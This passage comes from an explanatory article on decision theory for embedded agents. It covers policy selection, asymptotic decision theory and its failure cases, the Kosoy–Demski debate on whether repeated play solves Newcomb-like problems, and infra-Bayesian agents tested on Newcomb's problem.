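The agent has to choose its policy during that period, but the theory doesn't determine when that is. If the agent waits until its inductor has run longer than the predictor's, it already knows the prediction and takes both boxes. If it chooses too early, the inductor's probabilities are still close to meaningless. The cut-off can rise with n, but a slow rise delays all learning. If it rises like the base-2 logarithm of n, for instance, the agent will choose its policy on day 2^1,000, or about day 10^301, with the beliefs it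 could have used on day 1,000 without a cut-off.

Some information may also arrive before any reasonable cut-off. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but better than never existing. The agent should choose a policy of planting flowers before it knows that it exists. But if it already knows from its axioms or first observations that it exists, it has no reason left to plant them.

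Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage of the inductor could decide how to use the early one, but that leaves open which stage to trust first. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problem, though it solves more problems than any other he knew of. It doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because if the cut-off keeps rising, the early stage will eventually find the argument against crossing.

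### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory dates from 2016, and a forum user called Diffractor revised it in 2018. It gets ASP right without exploration. The theory represents a decision problem as an embedder, a function that takes a strategy as input. The agent uses its inductor to estimate what the embedder returns for each strategy on a list, and copies the strategy with the highest estimate.

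In ASP, the agent can put "always one-box" into the slot. The predictor in this imagined problem then faces a program that always one-boxes, so it fills the box and the payoff is $1,000,000. Putting in "always two-box" gives only $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, and the real predictor learns that it does. Demski explains in *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* that the agent succeeds because it expects that copying another agent's strategy will get it what that agent gets.

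The agent also has to find out which embedder describes its situation. It tests each embedder on a list by inserting itself and checking whether the estimated payoff matches the payoff it actually expects. Among those that pass, it uses the one that offers the highest payoff.

Demski found that this could go badly in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In one embedder, the other driver reacts to whatever strategy is in the slot. If that strategy is to go straight, the other driver learns to swerve, so an agent that uses this embedder goes straight. If the other driver is a copy of the agent, it reasons the same way, and they crash. Demski first suspected that any repair would also lose the right answer in ASP, but then decided that the test was at fault because it checks the embedder with the agent itself in the slot, when it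 should use the strategy that the agent is going to copy.

Diffractor objected that the agent would not keep crashing. The embedder would keep predicting that the other driver swerves, the agent would keep getting less than predicted, and the embedder would eventually fail the test. But the revised theory still had trouble with chicken. Suppose a driver gets 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash. Two identical drivers with separate random numbers do best if each swerves 90 percent of the time, for an average of 0.81 each. Diffractor's agents follow this strategy only 90 percent of the time. The rest of the time they use an embedder that leads them to go straight, so they crash, and their average falls to 0.729.

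*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) fixes this with a stricter test. An embedder now also fails if the payoff it gives for a strategy differs from the payoff the agent expects if it uses that strategy, unless the agent is very unlikely to use that strategy. Diffractor proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best response to its true situation then tends to zero or below. The proof assumes that the list of embedders is finite, that it includes a correct one that passes the tests, and that the agent's estimates are accurate on average. Diffractor thought the largest obstacle to a more general result was that a correct embedder might not pass the tests.

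Longer lists cause another problem, because the agent always believes the most optimistic embedder that it hasn't ruled out. Suppose pressing a button gives the agent an electric shock every time. An infinite list could include, for every number n, an embedder in which the button gives n shocks and then rewards the agent forever. However many shocks the agent has had, the list still includes an embedder in which the next press brings the reward, so the agent never stops pressing.

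The theory also has "evil" problems. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 into whichever of two boxes the agent won't take, and one of the boxes is pretty enough to be worth $10 by itself. Always taking the same box looks good whenever the agent has been choosing the other one. The estimated earnings of the two fixed strategies are equal when the agent takes the pretty box 50.5 percent of the time. Each strategy would then earn $505 on average, but the agent always gets an empty box and earns an average of about $5.

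### Whether repeated play removes the problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents through the mathematical theory of learning, doubted that decision theory needed these constructions. In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that one can't separate how an agent should decide from how it learned about its situation. An agent in Newcomb's problem believes the predictor is reliable, and a realistic agent must have learned this from experience. If it has played many times, it has also seen that one-boxing is followed by a full box. Kosoy concluded that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box, because one-boxing gets it the money.

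This is true if the predictor forecasts the actual choice, but Bell and colleagues' theorem shows that it fails if the predictor responds only to probabilities. Kosoy made a similar distinction later in the discussion. A predictor can be perfect only if the agent doesn't choose at random or the predictor has access to the agent's random numbers. She thought an agent would find it much harder to learn about a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities.

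Demski asked what would happen in a repeated version of ASP, with a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and it will one-box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will take both boxes. Kosoy didn't consider this a failure, because an agent has no reason to care what a predictor is said to predict if the predictor is weak enough. She had once joked about a "predictor" that always defects and has a comment in its code saying it does so only because it knows the other player will defect.

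Demski replied that even a predictor that learns from past choices might not be enough, because an agent may care too little about later rounds. Suppose the predictor simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and gains it $1,000,000 in the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, one-boxing is worthwhile only if

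δ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that δ must be above 1/1,000. With payoffs of 10 and 5, it must be above 1/2. Kosoy accepted this but thought that an agent with a lower δ should take both boxes, since it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. She was interested in agents that value the future highly, because others have no time to learn.

Demski's stronger objection concerned a predictor that is right in the first round. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and time to think before they play. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it can learn from similar problems without playing any rounds. A one-boxing agent would then find $1,000,000 in the first box. A two-boxing agent gets less in that round, so its preference for early rewards can't justify its choice. The same difficulty arises if the agent expects this to be its last Newcomb-like problem,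 since it has no later rounds to protect.

Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and reliable from the start, because the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski agreed that the agent could do this, but saw no reason why it would. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round. The agent might have met many other predictors before, but then it would have learned from them that one-boxing fills the box.

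By this point the two were closer than their starting positions suggest. Demski proposed that the agent use the first part of its thinking time to practise on smaller problems chosen at random, trying in each only to do well in that one problem. It could learn in this way that it sometimes pays to decide early, while a weaker predictor can still follow. Kosoy found this reasonable and described how her own kind of agent could learn the same thing in repeated play:

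1. Before each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including its random numbers, and tries to run it.
2. The predictor succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too expensive. In that case, it may assume that the agent two-boxes.
3. The agent can learn the rule "if I run no expensive programs and one-box, the box is full".
4. The rule guarantees $1,000,000 a round. If the agent can't trick the predictor, nothing pays more, so it learns to follow the rule.

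So repeated play can solve ASP if the agent learns from experience that thinking for too long empties the box. In Demski's case, where the predictor is right in the first round, the agent needs that experience before it has played. His practice problems are meant to supply it, but he described them only as a model and proved nothing about them.

The rule in Kosoy's example is an incomplete hypothesis. It guarantees a payoff if the agent doesn't run a computationally demanding program, but doesn't specify what happens if the agent does. Kosoy and Diffractor later developed this approach into infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed average payoff.

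Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box when it is full and 1 in the transparent box. Their predictor reads the agent's policy, like the one that led the reinforcement learner to take both boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the opaque box is full with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). Each extra percentage point of one-boxing raises the expected payoff from the opaque box by 0.1 × (2α − 1) and lowers the expected payoff from the transparent box by 0.01. One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent one-boxed in those cases.

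The agent succeeds where the reinforcement learner fails because it compares whole policies. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, not even that the predictor responds to its probabilities, which is the part Kosoy expected to be difficult.
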